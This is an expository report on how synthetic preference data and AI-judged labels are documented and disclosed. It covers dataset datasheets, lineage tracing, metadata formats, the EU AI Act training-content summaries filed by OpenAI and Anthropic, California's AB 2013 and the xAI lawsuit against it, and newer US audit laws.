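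GPT-4 then read all four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a written reason. The team had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, some from UltraFeedback and some from other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and any two students agreed 55% to 58% of the time. Because ties were allowed, random choices would have agreed about 33% of the time.

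This covers most of the questions missing from the original datasheet, but two gaps matter. In describing the labelling, the team identified the judge only as "GPT-4", although OpenAI had more than one release under that name in 2023. The team gave version numbers for several of the open models that wrote answers. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models that wrote answers, so if the random draw was even, it graded its own work for nearly a quarter of the prompts. GPT models scored best on all four qualities. Those scores may well have been fair, but the overlap belongs in a good datasheet.

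Many developers train on data derived from the published scores rather than on the scores themselves. Cui and colleagues derived 340,025 comparisons from them, but a popular simplified version keeps only one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt. To examine the effect of this simplification, *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from the simplified version with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The paper concludes that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

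This evidence is modest because it comes from a single safety scorer and Cui and colleagues did not try to include conversations about safety. Even so, someone had to choose a rule for turning four scores into one winner, and a different rule would have produced different labels from the same scores. The datasheet should state that rule and identify who applied it, especially when a different team collected the scores.

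Olmo 3 needs a different kind of entry because some of its preference pairs had no judge. For those pairs, its developers always preferred the larger model's answer, so an unmodified datasheet might have left the labelling question nearly empty. The names of the two models that generated the answers therefore belong under labelling as well as collection. Ai2 also released the pairs.

Frontier companies publish much less. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose. The December 2025 edition includes the center's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which relies heavily on the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to that card, the training data included public web pages, third-party data, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and "data we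 generated internally at Anthropic".

The phrase "generated internally" is ambiguous. Stanford CRFM counted it as a disclosure that models generated data. But elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic mentions internal teams that produce human-written data, so the phrase could refer to employees, Claude or both. A reader of the system card alone could not tell whether any of the preference labels came from a model.

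The index's first 18 indicators concern data, and Anthropic scored on only three of them. It received credit for its general methods of acquiring data, for details of its web crawler and for telling users when it trains on their conversations. It scored zero for both the sources and the purpose of its synthetic data, saying both times that the information was proprietary and that disclosure would harm its competitive position. The indicator on sources required little detail. Stanford CRFM's sample of an adequate answer is a single sentence naming an earlier model and an early version of the current one.

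A month later, Anthropic's post about Claude's new constitution gave some of the purposes but not the sources. Anyone assessing a company's documentation therefore has to look beyond the system card, because relevant facts may appear only in a blog post or may not be published at all.

One indicator in the index covers the instructions that a company gives to people who create data, but the two indicators on synthetic data cover only the data's source and purpose. A company could earn both points without revealing the constitution or the prompt that its models followed.

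### Following documentation upstream

Even a good datasheet usually lists only a dataset's immediate sources, which may have sources of their own. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how far back readers can trace a dataset's origins using public documentation. For *Tracing the Roots*, they took 83 popular post-training text datasets, covering mathematics, code, science and general conversation, and had AI agents trace the ancestors of each one.

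For each dataset, one agent read its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets and models, and looked for links to papers, blog posts and code. Other agents fetched these and cleaned up the text. A third group identified which datasets the creators had used rather than only mentioned, and recorded the type of relationship, a confidence level and the supporting passage. A final agent merged duplicate names and removed impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly derived from it. People reviewed the low-confidence links. The process then repeated for each new source, stopping at datasets that had no documented ancestors or dated from before 2020.

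The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had the longest ancestries, averaging 2.92 steps compared with 1.05 for general datasets. The longest chain had nine steps. The number of new general datasets with no documented ancestor fell from 41 in 2024 to five in 2025, so recent datasets increasingly reuse older ones.

Reusing datasets can introduce duplicate items. Open-instruct-v1 draws on both Self-Instruct and Alpaca, which the agents traced back to Self-Instruct. Li and colleagues compared the text of its items and found that 46.48% of the dataset was redundant. They counted only exact matches of the instruction, input and output, so their figure would miss lightly edited copies. Redundancy this high was rare, and only 17 of the 83 datasets were above 1%.

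Reuse also spreads questions from benchmarks, the tests developers use to measure a model's ability. A model that has trained on those questions gets an inflated score. Caco-1.3M, a set of reasoning problems, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 questions (37.95%) in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level mathematics benchmark. Its creators did not list Omni-MATH as a source. The questions came through two other datasets, which contain 79.48% and 57.97% of the benchmark. Li and colleagues found such contamination in 19 datasets across five benchmarks.

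Documentation for these datasets was therefore more useful than it looked, but only to a reader who could follow hundreds of links. Caco's creators may have described their direct sources accurately and still unknowingly passed on test questions. Cui and colleagues were more open about UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues found that it contained 811 of the 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, but Cui and colleagues had already announced that they included the whole benchmark. They had also checked their prompts against only three other test sets, removed 48 matches and advised users to run their own checks.

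The method depends on what creators choose to write. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recover a source that someone omitted or concealed. When documentation was vague, such as only saying "based on", the agents inferred the relationship or recorded it as direct copying by default. The text comparisons confirm many of the overlaps, but Li and colleagues report no overall error rate for the 971 links.

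A further limit for preference data is that every point in the graph is a dataset, so models do not appear as ancestors. If GPT-4 had judged two datasets with no shared sources, the graph would show them as unrelated even though the same model's preferences shaped both. It would also omit the generator's own undisclosed sources, which Hohensinner and colleagues warn about. A lineage graph for synthetic preference data needs separate points for generators and judges, which requires developers to name them consistently.

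### Formats that software can read

Li and colleagues needed language models to extract sources from ordinary prose. Structured metadata would make much of that work unnecessary, and two formats are the obvious candidates.

Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files, columns, creators and licence in a standard form that search engines and training software can read. An optional extension for responsible AI includes fields for the annotation procedure, the number of annotations per item, the annotators' demographics and any machine annotation tools, where a developer could list the judge. The original version had no dedicated field for a generator, so a developer would have to name it in the free-text account of how the data was collected.

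SPDX is a Linux Foundation standard for listing the components of a piece of software. Version 3.0, also from 2024, added a dataset profile with fields for the collection process, preprocessing, known biases and intended use. The profile has a field for the sensor that captured the data, but none for a model that wrote or judged it. A developer can still list a model as a separate component and record that it generated a dataset. This is a better way to record lineage than a sentence in a description, because software could then find every dataset generated by the same model. Developers would still need to agree on how to identify the judge, since the link does not show whether a model wrote the answers or chose between them.

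Neither format has a standard place for the constitution, the rule for combining scores or the discarded pairs. Developers could agree on a small extension that adds these fields, and the tools that produce the data could fill in some of them. Argilla's documentation for distilabel, an open-source data-generation tool, describes a judging step based on UltraFeedback's four qualities. The step adds columns for each item's ratings, the reasons for them and the name of the judging model. A script could copy the judges' names into the dataset's metadata, although a name alone does not identify the exact release.

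### The case against relying on cards

A sceptic can fairly object that nobody has to publish these documents, nobody checks them, and the companies with the most influential models leave out the most. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' integrity and doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets, acknowledged that a datasheet takes time to write and may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information.

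Carelessness is a problem as well as secrecy. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams at Google often copied the finished card of a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and carried its errors over. When teams were unsure of an answer, they wrote "N/A". Copying is especially tempting with synthetic datasets because developers can regenerate them every few weeks with a new judge and an otherwise identical pipeline. Filling in names and counts from the record of the current run would prevent the most obvious mistakes. Separate entries for "unknown", "withheld" and "not applicable" would help show why an answer is missing. The experts whom Pushkarna and colleagues consulted regarded known gaps as important information.

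Developers have some incentive to write good cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This incentive is probably weaker for a company that sells access to a closed model, since its customers can try the product without knowing what went into the training data.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a card as proof, but it is weaker against a specific card than a vague one. Cui and colleagues named their sources, models and scoring method, and other researchers used those details to find contamination and question the labels. If a company writes only that it generated some data internally, outsiders have nothing to test. The best argument for a legal minimum for disclosure is that a voluntary system lets the company choose which kind of statement to make.

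## What the EU training-content summary requires and what companies have filed

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used to train them. General-purpose models can handle many kinds of task, and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 and cover every stage of training, including alignment, which uses preference data. Developers of free, open-source models must publish a summary too.

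### Purposes, deadlines and fines

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives five purposes for the summary. It should help copyright holders learn what kinds of content a developer used and enforce their rights, and help people exercise their rights over personal data. It should let companies that build on a model judge how varied its data is, and let researchers examine its limitations and risks. It should also support fair competition, since users and other companies may want to know whether a developer trained a model on their data or on the output of their own models.

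Copyright gets the most attention, and this determines how much detail developers must give. They must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, but they can describe synthetic data in a few lines. The notice discusses synthetic data mainly in connection with competition and evasion, because a developer could otherwise hide a source by passing its content through another model. A list of source models is enough to address both concerns. None of the five purposes is to inform the public about the behaviour a developer tried to teach. The research purpose comes closest, because anyone studying a model's risks would want to know what its judge rewarded.

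The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and developers must publish a new model's summary by the day the model enters the EU market. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

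If a developer trains a released model on more data, it may have to update the summary, normally every six months and sooner for a significant change. A new round of preference training could therefore require an update. Developers of models released before August 2025 may declare gaps where they can't recover the information. The notice makes no such allowance for newer models, so their developers now have a legal reason to keep a generation record that at least names the models they used to generate data.

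### Section 2.5, field by field

The template divides data sources into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web crawls, user data, synthetic data and everything else. Section 2.5 covers synthetic data that the developer, or someone working for it, created to train a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The notice specifically mentions distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, and alignment, with reinforcement learning from AI feedback as the example. The law therefore plainly covers synthetic preference data.

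A developer has to enter little in the summary, as the earlier example dataset shows. In that dataset, Model G wrote the answers and Model J chose between them. Suppose Model J is on the market and Model G is the developer's own unreleased model.

| Field in Section 2.5 | What the developer must enter | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer create synthetic data, or have it created, to train the model? | Yes or no | Yes |
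| Modality | Text, image, video, audio or other | Text |
| General-purpose models on the market that generated the data | Their names, with links to their own summaries where available | Model J |
| Other models that generated the data, including the developer's unreleased ones | "Information" about them, including a general description of their training data if known and needed to protect legal rights or prevent evasion | Model G, an internal language model trained mainly on web text and code |
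| Additional comments | Optional | None |

A reader would learn that two models were involved, but not that one wrote the answers and the other judged them. The form has no field for the judge's prompt, the constitution, the filters or the share of the data that models produced. The summary also would not show how inconsistent the judge was, which pairs were discarded or how the filter affected refusals.

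The Commission deliberately chose not to require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. According to its notice, they need only report the total size for each modality within one of three very broad ranges. For text, the top range starts at 10 trillion tokens. The example's 40,000 pairs would come to roughly 40 million tokens, or 0.0004% of that threshold. A dataset far too small to affect the reported total can still influence how often a model refuses.

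Other parts of the same dataset would appear elsewhere in the summary. The 2,000 prompts from chatbot users belong under user data in Section 2.4. If the developer had paid people to label some of the pairs, those labels would belong in Section 2.6, which covers other sources. A reader could not tell from the form that these entries described one dataset.

### Cases the template leaves unclear

If employees wrote both answers in every pair and a model only chose the better one, a developer could argue that it does not have to name that model. Section 2.5 excludes the use of AI "to clean or enrich data" and gives depth maps and text descriptions of images as examples of enrichment. A preference label resembles an image description because a model adds it to existing material without changing that material.

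The better reading is that such labels count. The template expressly includes AI feedback, and the judgement is what AI feedback passes on to the model. If labels were only enrichment, the reference to AI feedback would cover only pairs whose answers also came from a model. A developer in doubt can name the judge and explain its role under additional comments, which takes almost no effort.

Developers are less likely to have to disclose filters, because removing pairs is cleaning on almost any reading, even if a model decides which ones to remove. If the quality filter in the example were a separate model, the developer would probably not have to name it.

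It is unclear whether the phrase "another AI model" covers a model that learns from its own outputs. In the self-rewarding experiments of Yuan and colleagues, each version of a model wrote and graded the pairs that trained the next version. An earlier version can reasonably count as another model, because the template identifies models by versioned names and has a field for unreleased ones. The phrase fits less well when a model writes an answer during reinforcement learning, grades it with the same weights and immediately learns from the grade. But the word "another" is in the introductory note, not in the yes-or-no question at the top of the section. That question covers any AI-generated data that the developer created to train the model, so a developer who answered "no" would be relying on the wording of the note alone.

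The rules for public datasets leave a larger gap, and finding it requires no strained reading. A developer who downloads a synthetic dataset such as UltraFeedback must report it in Section 2.1 with other public data, but has to name only "large" datasets there, meaning those that exceed 3% of all the public data it used in the same modality. For a developer that used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. UltraFeedback contains about 256,000 answers, and even at 1,000 tokens each, the threshold would be nearly 600 times its size.

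The developer could instead cover UltraFeedback in a general description of its smaller datasets. According to the template, this description "could" mention that some of the content is synthetic. The developer would not have to name GPT-4, UltraFeedback's judge, anywhere.

What a developer must disclose can also depend on how it buys the data. If a contractor generates preference pairs to order, the developer must report them in Section 2.5 and name any released models the contractor used. If the developer buys the same pairs as a finished private dataset, they seem to fall under Section 2.2.2 instead. The developer then has to name the dataset only if it is publicly known, and otherwise must describe its content in general terms, including whether it is synthetic.

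### The filings for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

Two summaries show how differently companies fill in the same form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out the day before the model entered the EU market. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated the day that model was released.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
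| Date of the summary | 2 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Modalities of synthetic data | Text, image, video and audio | Text and image |
| Released models that generated it | OpenAI's own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4" | No names, only speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models |
| Other models that generated it | Specialised internal and third-party models, unnamed | Anthropic models not on the market, unnamed |
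| Purpose of the synthetic data | Filling gaps where training data is scarce; possible uses include instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety | Not given |
| Additional comments on synthetic data | None | None |

OpenAI's answer is more useful because it names models an auditor can investigate. If GPT-6 Astra shared an odd habit with GPT-5.5, the filing would document one way the habit could have passed between them. But the word "including" means the list may be incomplete. The filing also doesn't specify which GPT-5.6 model generated the data, though that family has at least two, Luna and Sol. OpenAI did not link to the earlier models' summaries, which a reader would need to trace the lineage further back.

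Leaving out the names of the third-party models may be a more serious omission. A developer must name an outside model if it is general-purpose and on the market. OpenAI calls these models specialised, which may justify not naming them, but readers cannot check whether that description is accurate.

Anthropic's filing omits more. Anthropic states that its unreleased models generated "some" of the synthetic data, which implies that released models generated the rest. The template requires the names of released general-purpose models, but Anthropic gave only broad types such as "large language models", which would describe almost any generator or judge in use today.

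Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic mentions preference data, listing "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the general section among the contents of its text and image data. It does not explain who or what supplied the preferences. Commissioned human labels belong in Section 2.6 of the template, where Anthropic mentions only physical texts it acquired. Read literally, the filing implies that Anthropic commissioned no human labels for Claude Opus 5, but the answer may be incomplete. Anthropic's January post about Claude's constitution is more informative on this point than the legal filing.

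Neither company had to reveal whether models supplied 5% or 95% of its preference labels, and neither did so voluntarily. A vague summary can also stay accurate for longer. The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions if their content is identical. A change of judge between versions would require a new filing if the summary described the judge, but a summary that doesn't mention judges could remain accurate. OpenAI states that its disclosures about types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

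### How outsiders have graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin evaluates the filings with a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz developed with funding from Mozilla and described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The method has 242 metrics, most tied to particular pieces of information in the template, and 28 of the metrics concern synthetic and other data. An evaluator scores each metric as 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives more weight to the important ones, and a second person checks the scores. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness feed into a transparency grade, and scores for accessibility and comprehension feed into a usefulness grade.

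In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four labelled summaries, for the models SmolLM3-3B, Apertus, Bielik v3 and Bria 3.2. They also assessed a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness, compared with 33.30% and 24.54% for Phi-4. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty had been in force for five months. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* called this absence the most worrying finding.

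The number of filings rose as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and evaluated 38 of them. The lab believed about 20 more models should have had one. Most summaries averaged a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Only one came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab also complained of vague language about synthetic data despite the explicit fields for it. Its later list, *Discovered Public Summaries*, has 44 entries but does not include GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's filing has no score there to compare with Anthropic's.

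The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56.45% for transparency and 48.92% for usefulness. For synthetic and other data, the scores are 51.21% and 41.46%. These scores combine several measures, so they do not mean that Anthropic supplied about half of the information. Its answers scored 100% for consistency and correctness but only 30.85% for completeness and 26.15% for clarity, while 100% for accessibility offset 0% for comprehension. The evaluators had only public documents to work from, so they could not have confirmed which models Anthropic used, despite the full marks for correctness.

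The scores are also an imperfect guide to how much a reader can learn from a summary. In its summary for SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face put information about released generators in the field for unreleased ones and omitted the correct field. Its section on synthetic and other data scored 0% for usefulness, while Anthropic's scored 41.46% despite naming no generators. High scores can be misleading because the method skips follow-up questions when a developer answers "no". Bria 3.2 scored 100% for transparency in this section, but its developer said it trained the model only on licensed data and had little to disclose.

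A low score does not show that a developer broke the law either, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who went further than they had to. They also acknowledge that they had not yet tested the method with developers, regulators or the summaries' intended users. For synthetic data, their comments are more informative than the percentages. They noted that Anthropic did not list the models that generated its data, which anyone can confirm by reading the form.

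### How much a public summary should reveal

The Commission has a reasonable case for a short form. Under Recital 107 of the Act, which explains the summary's purpose, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope rather than technically detailed, and trade secrets should be protected. The Commission therefore required specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights. It deliberately let developers keep private exactly how they curate data and train models, which would include judge prompts and filter thresholds. Protecting rights is also less of a reason to disclose preference data than scraped data, because a web page often has an owner who might object to its use, while a pair that two models produced usually has none.

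The think tank Open Future had proposed a blueprint for the Commission's template. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the Commission with adopting the blueprint's scope, from pretraining to alignment, but objects that the Commission replaced exact figures for dataset size and composition with broad ranges. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* adds that large developers were failing to meet even this weaker standard.

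Even if a summary gave exact figures for preference data, such as 40,000 pairs produced by models, an auditor would still not know what the judge had rewarded. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that the EU rules and similar ones in California will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems remain hidden. For preference data, the constitution is the clearest statement of such a rationale. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

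In 2025, Anthropic declined to disclose the sources of its synthetic data on competitive grounds, but OpenAI has since named three of its own models as sources. OpenAI's disclosure does not disprove Anthropic's argument, because a rival could learn more from the name of an unreleased model than from the name of one already on sale. But it makes refusing to name any model harder to defend, and Anthropic could have named its released models without describing unreleased ones.

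The Commission could close much of the gap without asking for anything technical. It could add tick boxes for whether each model wrote prompts, wrote answers or chose between answers, a field for the share of preference labels that came from models, given as a broad range, and a link to the constitution if it is public. The form already uses tick boxes and ranges for other types of data, so these additions would fit its format.

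### The confidential documentation

The AI Office can see much more than the public can. Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Office on request. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents, which for data include its type and origin, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, the number of data points, and any checks for bias or unsuitable sources. The developer must also explain the training process, its main design choices and what it designed the model to optimise for. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also cover adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

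In the example, the developer would have to describe the quality filter and could hardly explain its design choices without mentioning the constitution. But Annex XI has no specific entry for a constitution or a judge. A general account of the alignment method might meet the annex's requirements without disclosing how often the judge's verdicts contradicted each other.

The Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show compliance, includes a standard documentation form. The entry on obtaining and selecting data should describe how the developer annotated the data and which models and methods it used to generate synthetic data. This goes further than Section 2.5, which only requires the developer to identify the models. An honest description of the methods should show which model wrote the answers and which judged them, but the form has no separate field for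 the judge's prompt, the constitution or the discarded pairs, so the level of detail depends on the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic state in their summaries that they have signed the Code. As Blankvoort and colleagues note, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has not committed to using the documentation form. It must still provide the AI Office with the information in Annex XI, because the Act requires this even of companies that don't sign the voluntary Code. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk must publish the summary but are exempt from the confidential documentation, so the few lines in Section 2.5 may be all that the Act requires of them on synthetic data.

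Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In principle, the AI Office could request a generation record to check whether a developer had named the right models in Section 2.5. A request for the constitution out of general interest in a model's values would be harder to justify, because the power is tied to compliance with the Act.

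WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to keep their confidential and public documents consistent. If a developer named three generator models in its public summary and five in its confidential form, the AI Office could easily spot the difference. It would have more trouble finding a judge model that the developer left out of both.

### Requests and enforcement since August 2026

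The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

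The requests covered training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

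Nothing in the press coverage indicates that the Commission asked about synthetic data or AI feedback. In The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a Commission spokesman describes the questions as mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. By Virkkunen's account, a company that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions might not have received a copyright request.

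A company that ignores a request risks a second request and then a fine for not replying. The Commission can also evaluate models, order changes and, as a last resort, fine a company for breaking the rules themselves. Under the 2025 notice, the AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the summary template correctly, but will not check whether the developer used particular works. A false entry about a judge could therefore go unnoticed unless a whistleblower, a leak or an inconsistency in the confidential documents gave the AI Office a reason to investigate.

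Later enforcement has focused on safety. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* in October 2026, and in late November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Fines over training summaries may not come soon. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against large platforms within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. At the same pace, the first fine over a summary would come no earlier than August 2027.

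The template does not appear to have changed, as the European Commission's download page offers only the July 2025 version. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promised to review the template "where necessary" and to consider other ways of helping copyright holders get the information they need. It did not mention synthetic data.

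## Disclosure and audit rules in the United States and China

The closest American counterpart to the EU summary is a California law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, to describe its training data on their websites. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022 and applies again before each substantial modification. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025) defines a substantial modification as one that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. A new round of preference training could therefore require new documentation.

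### The twelve items in AB 2013

The current text of section 3111, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, the number of data points, and the types of data or labels. They must say whether they bought or licensed the datasets, and whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information. They must also disclose any cleaning or processing and its purpose, and when they collected the data and first used it.

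The twelfth item is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". A developer can answer this with "yes". The developer may explain why it needed the synthetic data, but the law does not require this. Under this item, the developer also does not have to disclose the generator, the judge, the constitution or the share of the data that models produced.

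The definition of synthetic data generation also fits preference data poorly. According to FindLaw, the process uses seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This describes a model that writes new prompts in the style of old ones, but not one that chooses between two existing answers, so a developer that used a model only as a judge could plausibly say it did not use synthetic data generation. The developer would still have to disclose the types of labels, but could call them "preference labels" without explaining who or what assigned them.

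The bill was originally stronger. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* traces how objections about trade secrets and feasibility led legislators to replace "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and to accept general ranges for their size. An Assembly committee had justified the synthetic data item by citing the risks of bias and "model collapse", a decline in quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. Both risks depend heavily on how much synthetic data a developer used and how the developer filtered it, which a "yes" does not reveal.

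AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely route for enforcement, and that California's Justice Department requested money to monitor compliance. The state would first have to establish what counts as an adequate summary. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (Goodwin, 2026) found no official guidance, as of January 2026, on the line between required disclosure and trade secrets.

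### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that the law takes its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment, compels speech in breach of the First, and is too vague.

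In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Bernal considered the summaries probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

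The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a victory for California would not settle the constitutional claims.

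xAI's trade secret argument is weak for the synthetic data item, since a rival learns almost nothing from "yes". Its argument about compelled speech matters more for preference data, because it could also be used against a stronger law that required developers to name their judges or publish their constitutions. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could nullify other disclosure laws, including future ones.

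Supporters of the law make a safety argument as well as a consumer one. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the advocacy group CAIDP, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without data transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it. That is a good reason to require developers to disclose their filters, but AB 2013 only requires them to say that they filtered their data and why, which would not show whether the filter worked.

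### What companies have posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public systems in a few paragraphs. Its only sentence on synthetic data is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." In its EU filing for GPT-6 Astra, where the form required names, OpenAI identified three of its own models as generators.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets "generated using synthetic distilled data" among the company's proprietary sources. This suggests that the company trained on another model's outputs, though it does not name the model. The statement also includes the optional description of purposes, such as filling gaps in training data, improving safety, and teaching reasoning and tool use. It says the data labels describe qualities such as "friendly or positive, repetitive or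 negative". These are a small clue to what the company might reward, but the labels could have come from employees, contractors or a judge model. QuillBot, which sells a writing assistant, attributes its synthetic data to "both internal and third-party models" in *How was your training data acquired?*, but does not name them either.

Anthropic's statement is longer, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* rates it the most detailed of those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goodwin says that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose synthetic data as a general category without identifying specific datasets. According to Johnston in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Anthropic lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. A reader would probably conclude from this list that people supplied the preferences.

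Anthropic's other publications give a different impression. Its January 2026 post describes Claude ranking responses, and its EU filing for Claude Opus 5 mentions no commissioned human labels. The documents may cover different models, and the "internal generation" in the California statement could include Claude's rankings. Still, an auditor could not tell from the two legal filings who or what labelled Anthropic's preference data.

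Johnston also ran Anthropic's statement through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which classified it as 100% AI-generated. Pangram's developer claims that the program wrongly flags only one in 10,000 human-written texts, and Johnston concludes that the chance of AI authorship is about 99.99%. This mistakes the chance that the program flags a human-written text for the chance that a flagged text is human-written. Suppose the program checks 10,000 human-written statements and 100 AI-written ones, and catches 80 of the AI-written ones. It would flag 81 statements, of which one, or 1.2%, would be human-written. If there were only 10 AI-written statements and it caught eight, one of the nine flagged statements, or 11%, would be human-written.

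It is still likely that AI wrote the statement. Companies often use AI to draft routine documents, and Johnston got near-identical phrases by asking Claude to write a similar policy. But a detector cannot show whether the text is accurate, or whether an employee supplied the facts or checked the result, and Johnston says it often misses lightly edited AI text. Johnston found stronger evidence by reading the statement, which refers readers to system cards for the dates of data collection. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 did not contain them.

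### Whether the newer audit rules reach training data

AB 2013 does not require anyone outside the company to check the company's summary. Illinois will require independent audits starting in 2028, but under SB 315, a law about the safety of the most capable models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

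New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. These duties do not cover the contents of datasets.

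An audit could still reach preference data indirectly. If a developer's framework relied on refusal training as a safeguard, an auditor testing that safeguard would have good reason to ask which preference pairs trained the model to refuse and which pairs a filter had removed. The auditor would have much less reason to examine the training data if the framework listed only tests of the finished model.

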